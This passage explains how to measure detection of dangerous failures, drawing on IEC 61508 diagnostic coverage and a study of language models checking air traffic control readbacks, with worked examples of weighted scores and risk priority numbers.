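They also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents built on the same model, because such agents tend to fail together. The same caution applies to detection ratings. Two independent checks that each catch 58% of failures would together catch 82% (1 − 0.42²), improving the rating on Pandey and colleagues' scale from 4 to 2. If both miss the same failures, the rating stays at 4.

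Engineers who design safety electronics have a stricter measure called diagnostic coverage. Standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industry, use it for hardware with built-in tests:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

If a sensor has ten dangerous failures per billion hours and its self-test detects nine of them, coverage is 90%. Coverage is usually classed as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Below 60%, a test counts as having no useful coverage, so 58% and 38% would be treated the same.

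Diagnostic coverage counts only dangerous failures, so detecting many harmless ones doesn't raise it. A detection rate for a model's outputs usually counts both kinds. If a review catches nine misspelled greetings and misses one wrong dose, its detection rate is 90%, but its coverage of dangerous failures is 0%.

Coverage is harder to apply to machine learning. Engineers can calculate it from known failure rates for components such as resistors and memory chips, but a model has no fixed failure rate because its errors depend on its inputs. Coverage also counts only automatic tests, so a check that flags outputs for people to review would need separate evidence that the reviewers correct the errors.

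### Readback errors in air traffic control

In air traffic control, much depends on which errors a system detects. A controller gives an instruction by radio, and the pilot repeats it so that the controller can catch any misunderstanding. Software that follows the conversation could warn the controller about a wrong readback, but it would have to tell a harmless difference in wording from a wrong altitude.

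Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested language models on written versions of such exchanges. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information, and turned the average ratings into weights. Altitude, runway and callsign (the aircraft's name on the radio) each have a weight of 1.0, heading has 0.8, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" has 0.5, and speed and radio frequency each have 0.4. The weights measure only severity, not the likelihood of an accident.

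The first test asked models to extract the parts of 500 real instructions. Chang and colleagues scored the results in two ways that use the weights. One is the weighted share of parts that the model got right. The other, AR-Geo, penalises missing parts much more heavily and in effect works like this:

AR-Geo = 0.00001^(weight of missing parts ÷ weight of all parts)

An instruction might have a callsign, an altitude and a condition, with weights that add up to 2.5. If the model misses only the condition, the weighted share is 2.0 ÷ 2.5 = 0.80 and AR-Geo is 0.00001^0.2 = 0.10. If it misses only the altitude, the weighted share is 0.60 but AR-Geo is 0.01, so the model can't make up for a missing altitude by getting everything else right.

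Controllers also judged how acceptable 200 of the outputs were. Their judgements correlated at 0.68 with AR-Geo, 0.59 with the weighted share and 0.44 with F1, the standard measure, which treats all parts equally.

Chang and colleagues conclude that standard measures make models look safer than they are. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.74 but an AR-Geo of 0.54. But part of that gap comes from AR-Geo's harsh formula rather than the controllers' weights, since GPT-5.4's weighted share was 0.77, slightly higher than its F1. The better evidence for AR-Geo is that it agrees more closely with the controllers.

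The second test is closer to a detection check. Models rated each of 1,000 readbacks as correct, high risk, critical or extreme. Chang and colleagues made 300 readbacks correct and planted errors in the other 700. A wrong speed counted as high risk, a wrong altitude as critical, and two or more critical mistakes as extreme. The table shows results for models that saw no examples first.

| Model | AR-Geo in the first test | Right risk level | Risk level too low |
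|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.487 | 64.6% | 10.0% |
| qwen-plus | 0.343 | 53.0% | 4.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.338 | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.109 | 38.2% | 15.7% |

Qwen-plus and gpt-4o-mini extracted instructions about equally well and gave the wrong risk level about equally often, but gpt-4o-mini underrated the risk nine times as often. The percentages in the last column include the 300 correct readbacks, whose risk a model cannot underrate. Among the 700 readbacks with errors, gpt-4o-mini underrated the risk of about 66% and qwen-plus 7%.

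Software that underrates an error may still warn the controller about it. Chang and colleagues also report how far the ratings fell short, and their figure implies that more than nine in ten of gpt-4o-mini's underrated errors were only one level too low. Whether the controller is warned about these errors depends on which ratings trigger a warning. A critical error rated high triggers one if the software flags every readback not rated correct, but not if it flags only critical and extreme errors to limit interruptions.

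A model that rarely underrates risk can also raise many false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B underrated the risk of only 3.1% of readbacks, but it gave the right risk level for just 24.4%, so most of its other answers must have been too alarming or unusable. Giving gpt-4o-mini rules and examples cut its underrating from 45.9% to 4.9%, but the share of right risk levels rose only from 48.5% to 54.0%, so the instructions mainly replaced underrated risks with overrated ones.

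Models had particular trouble with conditions. "Climb to FL350" (about 35,000 feet) and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who follows the first may climb too early. A missing condition, like a dropped word in a transcript, doesn't produce a low confidence score, so software has to compare the readback with the original instruction.

### Measuring detection for the most severe errors

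An overall detection rate depends mostly on how many of the common errors are detected, and these may not be the dangerous ones. Suppose software checks 18,000 readbacks, of which 90 have a wrong radio frequency and 10 have a wrong altitude. If it flags 56 of the wrong frequencies and 2 of the wrong altitudes, it detects 58 of the 100 errors, a rate of 58%.

Suppose that, on Pandey and colleagues' scales, a wrong frequency has severity 6 and a wrong altitude has severity 9. The wrong frequency occurs in one readback in 200, which gives it an occurrence rating of 6. The wrong altitude occurs in about one in 2,000, which gives it a rating of 4.

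| Error | Detection rate | RPN with the overall rate of 58% | RPN with its own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frequency | 62% | 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 | 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 |
| Wrong altitude | 20% | 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 |

The two errors have the same risk priority number (RPN) when both are given the overall detection rate, but the wrong altitude has twice the RPN of the other error when each is given its own rate. The overall rate of 58% was measured, not estimated from miscalibrated scores, so even an accurate overall rate can give the wrong ranking.

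However, severe errors are often too rare for a precise estimate of the detection rate. When a check flags 2 errors out of 10, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 3% to 56%, which covers more than half of the ratings on the scale. If it flagged 20 out of 100, the interval would be 13% to 29%. The detection rating would then be between 7 and 9 and the RPN between 252 and 324, clearly above the RPN for a wrong frequency. But if one readback in 1,800 contains a wrong altitude, a team would need about 180,000 readbacks to collect 100 such errors.

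Planting errors is much faster. Chang and colleagues included 100 examples of each of seven kinds of error, so the rare and dangerous kinds were tested as much as the common ones. The overall result doesn't apply to real traffic because the kinds of error occur there in very different proportions. A team can use planted errors to measure the detection rate for each kind, then use records of real readbacks to estimate how often each kind occurs.
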